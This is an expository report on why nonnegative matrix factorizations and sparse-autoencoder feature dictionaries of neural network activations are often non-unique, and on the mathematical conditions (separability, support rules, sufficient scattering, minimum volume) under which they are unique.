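# Non-uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorization and the reliability of feature dictionaries for neural network activations

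## Decomposing neural network activations into features

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of nonnegative numbers by the product of two smaller nonnegative tables. Chemists and remote-sensing researchers were using it in the 1990s to separate mixtures into their ingredients. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have since applied NMF and related methods to the networks' internal activity. They hope the ingredients will be concepts a person can recognize, such as a dog's ear or a legal phrase. The set of ingredients is called a feature dictionary. A factorization is non-unique when other dictionaries fit the same data equally well, and this possibility affects how much anyone can rely on a dictionary from a single run of one algorithm.

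### Activations and the activation matrix

A neural network processes an input in layers, each made up of many simple units called neurons. For every input, each neuron outputs a number called its activation.

In an image network, the same neurons run at every position in the picture, so a layer's output is a three-dimensional array indexed by height, width and neuron. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) flattens the arrays from all the images into one activation matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per position in each image. Each position corresponds to a patch of the original image, and in deep layers a patch often has 256 or 512 numbers, one for each neuron. Many papers use the transpose of this matrix. Flattening discards the spatial arrangement, and shuffling the columns would make no difference to the factorization. *Acquisition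 of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applies the same method to a chess-playing network. Its layers have 256 neurons at each of the 64 squares, so 10,000 board positions give a matrix of 256 rows and 640,000 columns.

For a language model, each column corresponds to a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers often run the model over a large body of text and record activations inside its MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. These blocks multiply each token's vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's value, and multiply the result by a second matrix. The activations are the values just before the second multiplication. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic used 8 billion activation vectors from a small model with 512 MLP neurons.

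Each row of the matrix corresponds to a neuron, and usually does not have a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in their own model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. But polysemantic neurons can lower the loss even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but otherwise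 has to split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

So researchers look for directions instead. A feature in this sense is a vector with one entry per neuron that describes a pattern of neurons that fire together.

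### NMF, semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders

Write X for an activation matrix with m neurons and n inputs. The three methods that matter here all look for an approximation

X ≈ WH,

where W has m rows and k columns and H has k rows and n columns. The columns of W are the features, and together they make up the dictionary. The entries of H are the coefficients, which specify how strongly each feature is present in each input.

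For example, the activations of three neurons might be combinations of two features, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). An input with coefficients 2 and 1 has activations 2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). The middle neuron is nonzero in both features, so its value of 3 alone doesn't determine how much each feature contributed.

**NMF** requires every entry of W and H to be zero or more. The usual loss is the squared error ‖X − WH‖², the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries of X and WH. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave one algorithm for this loss and one for the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of mismatch. Both algorithms start from nonnegative guesses and repeatedly multiply each entry by a nonnegative factor, so no entry can turn negative and an entry that starts at zero stays zero. Lee and Seung proved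 that the loss never rises, but the algorithm can still settle on a solution that no small change improves while a better one exists elsewhere. The starting guesses influence where it settles. The user picks k, the loss and the starting point.

NMF needs nonnegative data. Many image networks produce nonnegative activations because their neurons use ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. Language models often use smoother functions that can output small negative values. The code in the *NMF* documentation of the software library Ecco sets these negative activations to zero before factorizing. It also extracts 10 features by default and starts from random values with a fixed seed. Rerunning it on the same data should therefore give the same dictionary, which helps reproduce a figure but is no evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

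**Semi-NMF** requires only the coefficients to be nonnegative. The features and the data may have entries of either sign. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, arrived at it by relaxing k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to one of k clusters and summarizes each cluster by its average. When k-means is written as a factorization, W contains the averages, and each column of H contains a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Semi-NMF allows the entries of H to be any nonnegative numbers. The loss is again the squared error.

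Ding and colleagues first hold H fixed and compute the best W directly by ordinary least squares, W = XHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹. They then hold W fixed and improve H with a multiplicative update that keeps it nonnegative, and repeat the two steps. They start from a k-means solution with 0.2 added to every entry of H, and typically need about 100 rounds. The user chooses k and the starting point, and may add a step that forces most entries of each feature to zero.

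A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small neural network that learns the dictionary by training. In Bricken and colleagues' version an encoder turns an activation vector x into coefficients

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ),

and a decoder rebuilds the activations as b + Wf(x). Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b and bₑ are learned offsets, and the columns of W are the features, each of length one. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Later variants replace the penalty with a hard rule, for instance keeping only the K largest coefficients.

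ReLU makes the coefficients nonnegative, so an SAE closely resembles semi-NMF. It differs in its encoder, which has to compute the coefficients by a fixed formula, and in the size of its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features for their 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 in most detail. Good reconstruction is easy at these sizes. A dictionary with one feature for each neuron already reproduces nonnegative activations exactly, but it reveals nothing new about them. Training therefore has to rely mostly on the sparsity requirement to select among dictionaries.

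| | Features (W) | Coefficients (H) | Loss | The user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | Nonnegative | Nonnegative | Squared error or Kullback–Leibler divergence | k, loss, starting point |
| Semi-NMF | Any sign | Nonnegative | Squared error | k, starting point, any added sparsity |
| SAE | Any sign, length one | Nonnegative, computed by the encoder, mostly zero | Squared error plus sparsity penalty | k, strength of penalty, random starting weights, training data |

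*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes k-means, principal component analysis (PCA), NMF and SAEs as minimizing the same squared reconstruction error under different constraints. The features a method finds therefore depend heavily on the constraints the researcher chooses.

### Why nonnegativity looked promising

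The idea that nonnegative factors are easy to interpret comes mostly from one demonstration. In a 1999 *Nature* article, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung factorized a collection of face photographs and obtained features that resembled noses, eyes and other parts of faces. In *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) credit this article with making the method famous, though they trace related ideas in the earth sciences to the 1960s. They repeated the exercise with 13,232 photographs and 49 features, and the features again resembled parts of faces.

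NMF tends to learn parts because its features cannot cancel one another. PCA, the standard alternative, allows negative numbers everywhere, so it can rebuild a face by adding one whole face-like image and subtracting bits of another. No single component has to look like anything recognizable. NMF can only add, so if one feature includes a moustache, no other feature can remove it, and the feature fits faces without moustaches poorly. This pushes features towards small, recurring pieces, with zeros elsewhere. The tendency can fail, for example with photographs of objects from very different viewpoints.

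Interpretability researchers adopted both the method and the argument for it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses NMF to group the neurons of an image classifier, on the grounds that the groups "seem more independent and semantically meaningful" than groups found without the nonnegativity constraint. The same year, Collins and colleagues turned each feature's coefficients into a heat map over the original images. With one feature, the heat map for photographs of a gymnast covered most of her body. With two, the features separated her midsection from her limbs. A third separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. *CRAFT* (2022) applies NMF to random crops of images and justifies the constraint on the grounds that it encourages zeros in both tables, so that each concept involves few neurons and each image few concepts.

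NMF reconstructs activations slightly less accurately than PCA. Fel and colleagues compared methods on the last layer of three image networks. On one of them, ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means.

Negative activations were an obstacle to applying NMF to language models. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge classical NMF unsuitable for neural network activations for this reason and report that work has largely moved to semi-NMF. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to the MLP activations of several language models. SAEs have become the more familiar tool for large language models.

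Much of the early case for nonnegativity rests on people looking at features and finding them sensible. Fu and colleagues tie the interpretability of NMF to its uniqueness, a connection that the interpretability papers tend to overlook. If the data really are sums of hidden components, a factorization explains them by recovering those components, and it can be trusted to do so only when the factorization is unique.

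### What researchers do with a dictionary

Researchers first label each feature by sorting the inputs by their coefficients for it and looking at the top of the list. If the top image crops all show rabbit ears, the feature gets the label "rabbit ears". Labelling thousands of features by hand is tedious, so researchers often use another language model to write the labels from the top passages.

A labelled feature can then be used to detect its concept in new inputs, where a large coefficient is taken as a sign that the concept is present. It can also be used for steering, in which adding a multiple of the feature vector to the activations while the model is running should push the output towards the concept. Features can also be used to erase a concept from a model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a procedure that runs semi-NMF separately on each layer's MLP activations, identifies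 the features specific to an unwanted concept, and edits the model's weights to remove them.

Much of this work is motivated by safety. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a particular feature as one use of a good decomposition, and Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* expresses the hope of eventually monitoring and steering models "from the inside". This would mean searching the dictionary for features connected with, for example, deception, and watching whether they become active. The search would work only if a dangerous concept that the model has also appears as a feature in the dictionary being searched.

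### Reordering, rescaling and what is left

Some arbitrariness is always there and does no damage. Nothing in X determines which feature comes first, so swapping two columns of W and the matching rows of H changes nothing but the numbering. Scale is equally free. In the example above, (2, 1, 0) with coefficient 2 and (4, 2, 0) with coefficient 1 contribute exactly the same activations. In symbols, for any permutation matrix P and any diagonal matrix D with positive entries,

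WH = (WPD)(D⁻¹PᵀH),

and both new factors satisfy the same sign constraints as the old ones. Fu and colleagues call this ambiguity unavoidable but inconsequential in most applications. The top inputs for each feature stay the same, and so do the label and the direction used for steering. A researcher only has to avoid comparing raw coefficients between features of different lengths. SAEs settle the matter by fixing every feature's length at one. They need to, because otherwise training could dodge the sparsity penalty by lengthening the features and shrinking the coefficients.

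Two dictionaries can fit the same data almost equally well yet contain different features. Ding and colleagues factorized a small table of five rows and seven columns into two features, once by semi-NMF and once by the singular value decomposition (SVD), which puts no constraint on signs. The errors were 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.27940 for SVD. Yet the first semi-NMF feature began 0.05, 0.40, 0.70, while its SVD counterpart began −0.41, 0.35, 0.66. Reordering and rescaling the features cannot turn one pair into the other.

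Those two methods had different rules, but for SAEs, a new random start can be enough to produce a very different dictionary (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025). Their paper, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, states that in concept discovery generally, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and the reconstruction error does not show which of them is meaningful. A published study nevertheless usually presents one labelled dictionary. If others would have fitted equally well, what can a reader learn about the network from the one reported?

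## How different factorizations fit the same data equally well

The reliability of a reported dictionary depends on how much the other dictionaries that fit the data equally well can differ from it. For small matrices this can be worked out by hand, and two neurons, two inputs and two features are enough to show the problem.

### What makes a factorization identifiable

Start from an exact factorization X = WH with k features, and let Q be any k × k matrix that has an inverse. Then

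WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H),

so the dictionary WQ also reproduces X exactly, with coefficients Q⁻¹H. If entries could have any sign, every such Q would give a valid solution. NMF allows only those for which WQ and Q⁻¹H contain no negative numbers. Reorderings and rescalings always pass this test. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, define a factorization as identifiable, or unique, if every other exact factorization with k features is a reordering and rescaling of it.

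If X has rank k, meaning that its columns span a k-dimensional space, then each alternative factorization is related to the original by some invertible matrix Q. Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008) explain in *Theorems on Positive Data* that the old and new features are both bases of that space, so each set can be written in terms of the other. They also use an older result, that a nonnegative matrix has a nonnegative inverse only if it is a reordering and rescaling. Any other Q therefore subtracts part of one feature from another or part of one coefficient from another, and it gives a valid factorization only if the entries are large enough to stay nonnegative.

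### An example with two neurons

Let the features be (3, 1) and (1, 3). An input with coefficients 2 and 1 has activations (7, 5), and an input with coefficients 1 and 2 has activations (5, 7). So W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]], H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and X = [[7, 5], [5, 7]].

Subtracting a third of feature 2 from feature 1 changes feature 1 to (8/3, 0). To compensate, we raise feature 2's coefficient on each input by a third of feature 1's coefficient. The first input is then 2·(8/3, 0) + (5/3)·(1, 3) = (7, 5), as before, and the second is 1·(8/3, 0) + (7/3)·(1, 3) = (5, 7). The error is still zero, but feature 1 no longer involves neuron 2.

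Each feature can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, and the nonnegative combinations of two arrows fill the wedge between them. With more features and neurons, the wedge becomes a cone with the features as its edges. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden describe NMF as the search for a cone with k edges that contains all the data and lies inside the positive region, where no activation is negative. If there is room between the data and the region's boundary, the edges may be able to move, giving a different factorization that fits the data equally well.

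If each feature is scaled to sum to one, it can be described by a single number, neuron 1's share. The original features have shares of 3/4 and 1/4, and the two data points, scaled the same way, have shares of 7/12 and 5/12. The wedge between the features must contain both data points, so feature 1 must have a share of at least 7/12 and feature 2 a share of at most 5/12. Nonnegativity requires only that shares lie between 0 and 1, so neuron 1's share can be anything from 7/12 to 1 in feature 1 and anything from 0 to 5/12 in feature 2. Every pair of values in these ranges fits the data with zero error.

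| Neuron 1's share in feature 1 | Neuron 1's share in feature 2 | Coefficients for (7, 5) | Coefficients for (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 and 5 | 5 and 7 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 8 and 4 | 4 and 8 |
| 7/12 | 5/12 | 12 and 0 | 0 and 12 |
| 1 | 5/12 | 3.4 and 8.6 | 0 and 12 |

The rows of this table would lead to quite different accounts of the network. In the first row, each feature is a single neuron, and both inputs contain both features. In the third row, each feature is a blend of the two neurons, and each input contains only one feature.

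*Structural Modelling of Dynamic Networks and Identifying Maximum Likelihood* (Gourieroux and Jasiak, 2022) gives the exact range of Q for any factorization with two features. Here the formula allows adding any multiple of feature 2 between −1/3 and 1/2 to feature 1, the same limits as before. With k features and the scale fixed, Q has k(k − 1) free entries, which is 2 for two features and 90 for ten. With three or more features, the constraints on these entries are no longer linear and the feasible set is not convex, so the midpoint of two valid solutions may not be valid.

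*Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (Qi, van der Heijden and Prins, 2025) shows the same thing with real data from a health survey that counts men and women in five categories of self-assessed health. Men make up 54.8% of the people in "very good" health and 37.9% of those in "very bad" health, with the other categories in between. Two hidden groups fit the table exactly as long as one is at least 54.8% male and the other at most 37.9%. The possible solutions range from groups that match the two outermost health categories to one group of all men and another of all women.

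### What extra inputs settle

Adding two inputs, (4, 0) and (0, 6), to the example makes the factorization unique. They lie on the two edges of the positive region, so the wedge has to span the whole region, and the only features that fit are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

But these are not the features the example started with. No nonnegative combination of (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives (4, 0), so those two features could not have generated that input. The most informative inputs they can generate are multiples of the features themselves, such as (6, 2) and (2, 6). These inputs narrow neuron 1's share in feature 1 to between 3/4 and 1, and more data from the same two features can't narrow it further.

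Adding only (4, 0) forces feature 1 to be (1, 0), but neuron 1's share in feature 2 can still be anything from 0 to 5/12. Gillis and Rajkó call it partial identifiability when the data determine some features but not others. Even so, feature 1's coefficients depend on the choice of feature 2. For the input (5, 7), feature 1's coefficient can be anything from 0 to 5, so the data don't determine whether this input contains feature 1.

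Uniqueness depends as much on requiring the features to be nonnegative as it does on the data. Semi-NMF drops this requirement by allowing negative entries in the features. As Donoho and Stodden point out, any cone fits strictly inside a larger one, so the cone spanned by the features can always be replaced by a larger one that still contains the data. Nonnegative coefficients alone therefore never give a unique factorization.

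### Zeros are not enough

The kind of subtraction that changed feature 1 is impossible if feature 1 is zero at some neuron where feature 2 is positive, because subtracting any amount of feature 2 would make that entry negative. Gourieroux and Jasiak prove that a factorization with two features is unique exactly when each feature has a zero where the other is positive, and the same is true of their coefficients.

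With three features this rule fails. Laurberg and colleagues give an example with six neurons and six inputs, in which H is the transpose of W. The three features are

(α, 1, 1, α, 0, 0), (1, α, 0, 0, α, 1) and (0, 0, α, 1, 1, α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Each has zeros where the other two are positive. The factorization is unique when α is 0.1 or 0.3 but not when it is 0.5 or 0.7, although the zeros are in the same places every time. For the last two values, the matrix

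Q = Q⁻¹ = ⅓ · [[−1, 2, 2], [2, −1, 2], [2, 2, −1]]

turns the features into another nonnegative set. With α = 0.5 the two dictionaries are as follows.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feature 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Original feature 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
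| New feature 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| New feature 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New feature 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

We can picture the neurons in a ring, with neuron 6 next to neuron 1. Each feature is a bump spread over four neighbouring neurons, and the new dictionary has the same bumps shifted by one neuron. Both dictionaries are equally sparse and tidy. Each new feature has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with two of the original features, so there is no obvious way to pair them up.

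In the cone picture, a slice through the data is a hexagon, and the three features are the corners of a triangle around it. The second solution is the same triangle turned upside down. When α = 0.5, no valid triangles lie between the two, so someone who tested the original solution by nudging its features would wrongly conclude that it was unique. In the two-neuron example, by contrast, the solutions form a continuous range.

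With α = 0.3, the factorization is unique even though every entry of X is at least 0.09. Donoho and Stodden argue that if every entry of X is positive, there must be many factorizations, because the cone can always shrink a little away from the walls. Their argument starts from a cone with one edge per neuron, so it covers the two-neuron example but not cases with fewer features than neurons.

### Three types of non-uniqueness

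In all these examples, the new features span the same space as the old ones. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, show that the features of alternative factorizations can all lie in the same subspace, all lie in different subspaces, or include both kinds.

Different factorizations can span the **same subspace**, as they do for the matrix [[7, 5], [5, 7]] and the ring of six neurons with α = 0.5. A matrix Q relates these solutions, and most uniqueness theory deals with this type.

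**Different subspaces.** Suppose six neurons each respond to one feature and a seventh is always on. Every input contains one of features 1 to 3 and one of features 4 to 6, each with coefficient 1, and all nine pairs occur. The seventh neuron's activation is always 1, and the two features present can split it in any proportion. For any t between 0 and 1, these features fit exactly:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
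|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − t |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − t |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − t |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | t |
| Feature 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | t |
| Feature 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | t |

No Q connects these solutions, because each value of t gives features that span a different space. The spaces can differ because X has rank 5, while an exact nonnegative factorization needs 6 features.

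Donoho and Stodden had already seen this type in an experiment. They made 256 small images of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions, and ran Lee and Seung's algorithm on them. The algorithm found all 16 combinations of limb and position, but several of the features also contained a faint copy of the torso. Pan and Doshi-Velez explain that this happens because the torso is in every image, so its pixels can be divided among the limbs in infinitely many ways. A neuron that is active on every input would cause the same problem in a network.

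**Both.** Take the matrix X = [[2, 1, 2, 1], [2, 3, 2, 3], [1, 1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1, 1], [1, 1, 1, 1]], with five neurons and four inputs. Each input contains one of features 1 and 2 and one of features 3 and 4, again with coefficient 1. Three of the dictionaries that fit exactly are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 3, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
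| B | (2, 2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) |
| C | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 0, 1, 1) |

Going from A to B moves the always-on fifth neuron to the other pair of features and changes the subspace. Going from B to C moves a shared piece, (1, 2, 0, 0, 0), from the first pair to the second without changing the subspace. The coefficients are identical in all three dictionaries, so a researcher who labelled features by their top inputs would give them the same labels each time. But steering with feature 3 would change one neuron under A and four under C.

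### Why two runs disagree

The discussion above concerns exact fits. Two runs on real activations can also give different dictionaries for three other reasons, each of which calls for a different response.

If two factorizations fit the data exactly equally well, comparing their errors or running the algorithm longer won't distinguish them. More data may not help either. In the statistical models that Gourieroux and Jasiak study, the estimate approaches the feasible set as observations accumulate, but it doesn't converge to a particular point in that set, and where it ends up can depend on the starting values. Rerunning the algorithm from new starting points can reveal that several solutions exist, but Gillis and Rajkó caution that it generally can't produce all of them.

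More often the fits are only nearly equal. Real activations never match WH perfectly, so researchers accept any factorization whose error is below some tolerance. Even when a single factorization fits best, very different ones can fall within that tolerance. In the two-neuron example with the inputs (4, 0) and (0, 6) included, the only exact solution has a share of 1 for neuron 1 in feature 1. Accepting a squared error of 2, which is 1% of the total squared activation of 200, lets that share fall to about 0.73.

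Laurberg and colleagues prove that if the underlying factorization is unique, small enough noise in the data causes only small errors in the features. How small the noise must be depends on its kind. They built images by adding together pictures of a man, a dog and the sun, and factorized them from 100 starting points, keeping the best result. As they added more random noise, the features got gradually worse. They then lowered the brightness where the man and the dog overlapped, so that the images were no longer sums of the three pictures. When the brightness was reduced past a certain point, the features changed abruptly into the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself.

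A run can also get stuck at a local minimum, a solution that fits better than nearby ones but is not the best overall. Finding the best factorization is NP-hard, so unless P = NP no efficient algorithm can always find it. The usual remedy, which *Initialization for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) recommends for random starts, is to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. Keeping only one result discards the poor solutions, but also any equally good alternatives. *A particle-based variational approach to Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018) instead uses restarts to collect different solutions that all fit well.

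Bad local minima may be less common than this suggests. In *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) compared the results of many algorithms in more than 400 experiments on text, images, audio and synthetic data, and found distinct local minima in only four. In the rest, solutions with similar errors were reordered, rescaled or rotated versions of one another. They count all of these as equivalent, but a rotation that does more than reorder the features gives a different dictionary by this report's definition. Their result is therefore evidence that distinct local minima are rare, but much weaker evidence that factorizations are unique. They also found that many algorithms slow down sharply well before reaching a minimum, so some apparent disagreements may come from runs that stopped too early.

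Finally, the two runs may have used different samples of data. A sample that includes (4, 0) and (0, 6) has one solution, while a sample without them has a range of solutions, even if both come from the same network. More data can help, because a large sample is less likely to miss rare inputs. To check whether sampling is responsible, a researcher can keep the data fixed and change only the starting point. If the dictionaries still differ and their errors match, the sample was not the only cause.

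## Conditions under which a factorization is unique

Showing that a factorization is unique takes a proof, not just repeated runs of an algorithm. Most uniqueness theorems cover exact fits, X = WH, and assume that the rank of X equals the number of features, k, which rules out dictionaries with more features than neurons. Some theorems need only a condition on the data, while others also need the analyst to adopt a rule for choosing among dictionaries that fit equally well, so the single answer partly reflects the analyst's preference.

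### Pure inputs and pure neurons

An input is pure if only one feature is active on it, and a neuron is pure if it is nonzero in only one feature. A factorization is separable if every feature has a pure neuron or, in another version of the definition, if every feature has a pure input. The term comes from Donoho and Stodden. Fu and colleagues note that remote-sensing researchers were already using the idea, because some pixels in an aerial image show only one material.

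A pure input's activation vector is a multiple of its feature. If each of the k features has a pure input, every other activation vector is a nonnegative combination of the pure ones, so the task is only to find those. Fu and colleagues describe a simple method that first scales every column of X to sum to one. The longest column must then be a pure input, because an average of several vectors is never longer than the longest of them. The method removes that column's direction from every column, picks the longest column again, and repeats until it has k features. This is fast, unlike NMF in general. The scaling step needs nonnegative features, so the method doesn't carry over directly to semi-NMF.

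Pure inputs alone don't make plain NMF unique. The two-neuron example still had a range of solutions after we added the pure inputs (6, 2) and (2, 6). The answer can be unique if the analyst also requires the features to be among the observed inputs, or if the features themselves have enough zeros. The simplest sufficient condition is that every feature has both a pure input and a pure neuron, but Gillis and Rajkó consider this too strong for most data sets.

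Pure neurons correspond to anchor words, which are commonly assumed to exist in topic modelling. There, the matrix records how often each word occurs in each document, and the features are topics. *Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) assumes that every topic has an anchor word, such as "soccer" for sports, which has probability at least p in that topic and zero in all others. The anchor word can be missing from most documents on its topic. With tens of thousands of words and 50 to 100 topics, very few words have to be anchors. Earlier proofs relied on the much more restrictive assumption that every document is about a single topic.

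Each feature needs its own pure neuron, one that responds to no other feature. A layer of 512 neurons therefore can't provide one for each of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary. A smaller dictionary could meet this condition, but polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, are common.

A large number of inputs makes pure inputs more plausible, but the number of pure inputs falls steeply as more features become active at once. Suppose that each of 4,096 features is active on the same fraction of tokens, independently of the others. If a token has 10 active features on average, 8 billion tokens should include nearly 900 pure inputs for each feature. If the average is 20, the same number of tokens should include only about one pure input for every 13 features. Real features are not independent, and a single feature active on every token would rule out pure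 inputs for all the others. Exactly pure inputs are therefore plausible for small dictionaries or very sparse coefficients, but much less so for a detailed dictionary of a language model.

Donoho and Stodden proved a uniqueness theorem that does not require pure inputs. It covers collections like their stick figures, in which the features form groups of alternatives, such as the positions of one limb. If each input contains one feature from every group, every combination occurs, and every feature has a pure neuron, then no other dictionary within the space spanned by the features fits. Pan and Doshi-Velez found that the theorem also requires at least three alternatives per group. With two groups of two, the four possible inputs can themselves serve as the dictionary, so that each input contains just one "feature". The requirement that every combination occurs is hard to meet at scale, since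 ten groups of ten features would need ten billion different inputs.

### Where the zeros have to be

A feature's support is the set of neurons at which it is nonzero. Huang and colleagues proved in 2014, and Pan and Doshi-Velez restate, that if a factorization is unique, no feature's support contains another's. The same holds for the sets of inputs on which the features are active.

For features, the reason is the subtraction from the two-neuron example: if feature 1 is positive wherever feature 2 is, we can subtract a little of feature 2 from it. The same argument works for coefficients. Write w₁ and w₂ for the two features and h₁ and h₂ for their rows of coefficients. If h₁ is positive wherever h₂ is, then h₁ − εh₂ stays nonnegative for a small enough positive number ε, and this identity gives a second factorization:

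w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ = w₁(h₁ − εh₂) + (w₂ + εw₁)h₂.

The coefficient rule is a serious problem for concepts that form a hierarchy. Suppose feature 1 means "dog" and feature 2 means "poodle", and the dog feature is active on every input that contains a poodle. Some of the dog feature's contribution to those inputs can then move into the poodle feature without changing the fit. If the two coefficients are always equal on poodles, all of that contribution can move, leaving a "dog" feature that is never active on poodles. More data won't help, because the dog feature will also be active on every new input that contains a poodle.

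A unique factorization therefore also can't include a feature that is active on every input or nonzero at every neuron. Zeros in the activations help meet this condition, because if a neuron's activation is exactly zero on some input, every feature active on that input must be zero at that neuron. ReLU networks produce many such zeros, but in many language models most zeros may exist only because the researcher clipped negative activations.

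Checking the support rule only requires comparing pairs of features. However, a fitted dictionary often has tiny positive values where the exact solution has zeros, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff below which values count as zero. An exact factorization that violates the rule is not unique, but one that satisfies it may not be unique either. For example, the ring of six neurons with α = 0.5 satisfies the rule and still has two solutions.

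### The sufficiently scattered condition

A weaker condition than separability explains when the ring is unique. Treat each input's k coefficients as a point in k-dimensional space, and consider the cone of vectors x that satisfy

x₁ + … + x_k ≥ √(k − 1) · ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The left side is largest relative to the length when all the entries are equal. A vector with one zero and all its other entries equal lies exactly on the boundary, so the cone contains the mixtures that are at least this even.

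Fu and colleagues call the coefficients sufficiently scattered if they meet two requirements:

1. Every vector in this cone is a nonnegative combination of the inputs' coefficient vectors.
2. Apart from reorderings of the axes, no set of k perpendicular directions has all the coefficient vectors among its nonnegative combinations.

With three features, we can draw this as a triangle whose corners are the pure inputs. A slice through the cone is the circle inscribed in the triangle. Separability requires data at all three corners, while sufficient scattering only requires the convex hull of the data to contain the circle, with its boundary touching the circle only where the circle touches the triangle's sides.

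In the ring, the six inputs form a hexagon inside this triangle, and each input contains two of the three features. The hexagon contains the circle and meets it at only three points if the stronger feature makes up more than two-thirds of the input's total coefficient. With α = 0.3 its share is 77% and the factorization is unique, even though no input is pure. With α = 0.5 its share is exactly two-thirds, so the hexagon touches the circle at three more points, and the second requirement fails because of the matrix Q that produced the alternative dictionary. With α = 0.7 the share is 59% and the hexagon cuts into the circle.

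Huang and colleagues proved that plain NMF is unique if both factors are sufficiently scattered and have rank k. The feature factor is sufficiently scattered if the neurons meet the same definition, with each neuron represented by its k entries across the features.

The condition can hold when many features are active at once. Suppose there are k ≥ 3 features and every combination of s features occurs, always with equal coefficients. A short calculation shows that the coefficients are sufficiently scattered whenever s < k/2, so nearly half the features could be active on every input. Fu and colleagues also report that randomly generated coefficients almost always satisfy the condition if each feature is absent from at least k − 1 inputs. However, their zeros were placed at random, while in the poodle example every input without the dog feature also lacks the poodle feature. This alone breaks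 the condition, however many inputs there are. Scattering is more plausible than purity for activations, but hierarchical features are a reason to doubt it too.

### Choosing the smallest dictionary

Plain NMF gives a unique factorization only if the features contain zeros, and many real features have none. One remedy is to choose the smallest-volume dictionary that fits the data. With three features, this means drawing the smallest triangle that encloses the data, an idea Craig proposed in remote sensing in 1994. Qi and colleagues name minimum volume and separability as the two main assumptions in proofs of uniqueness.

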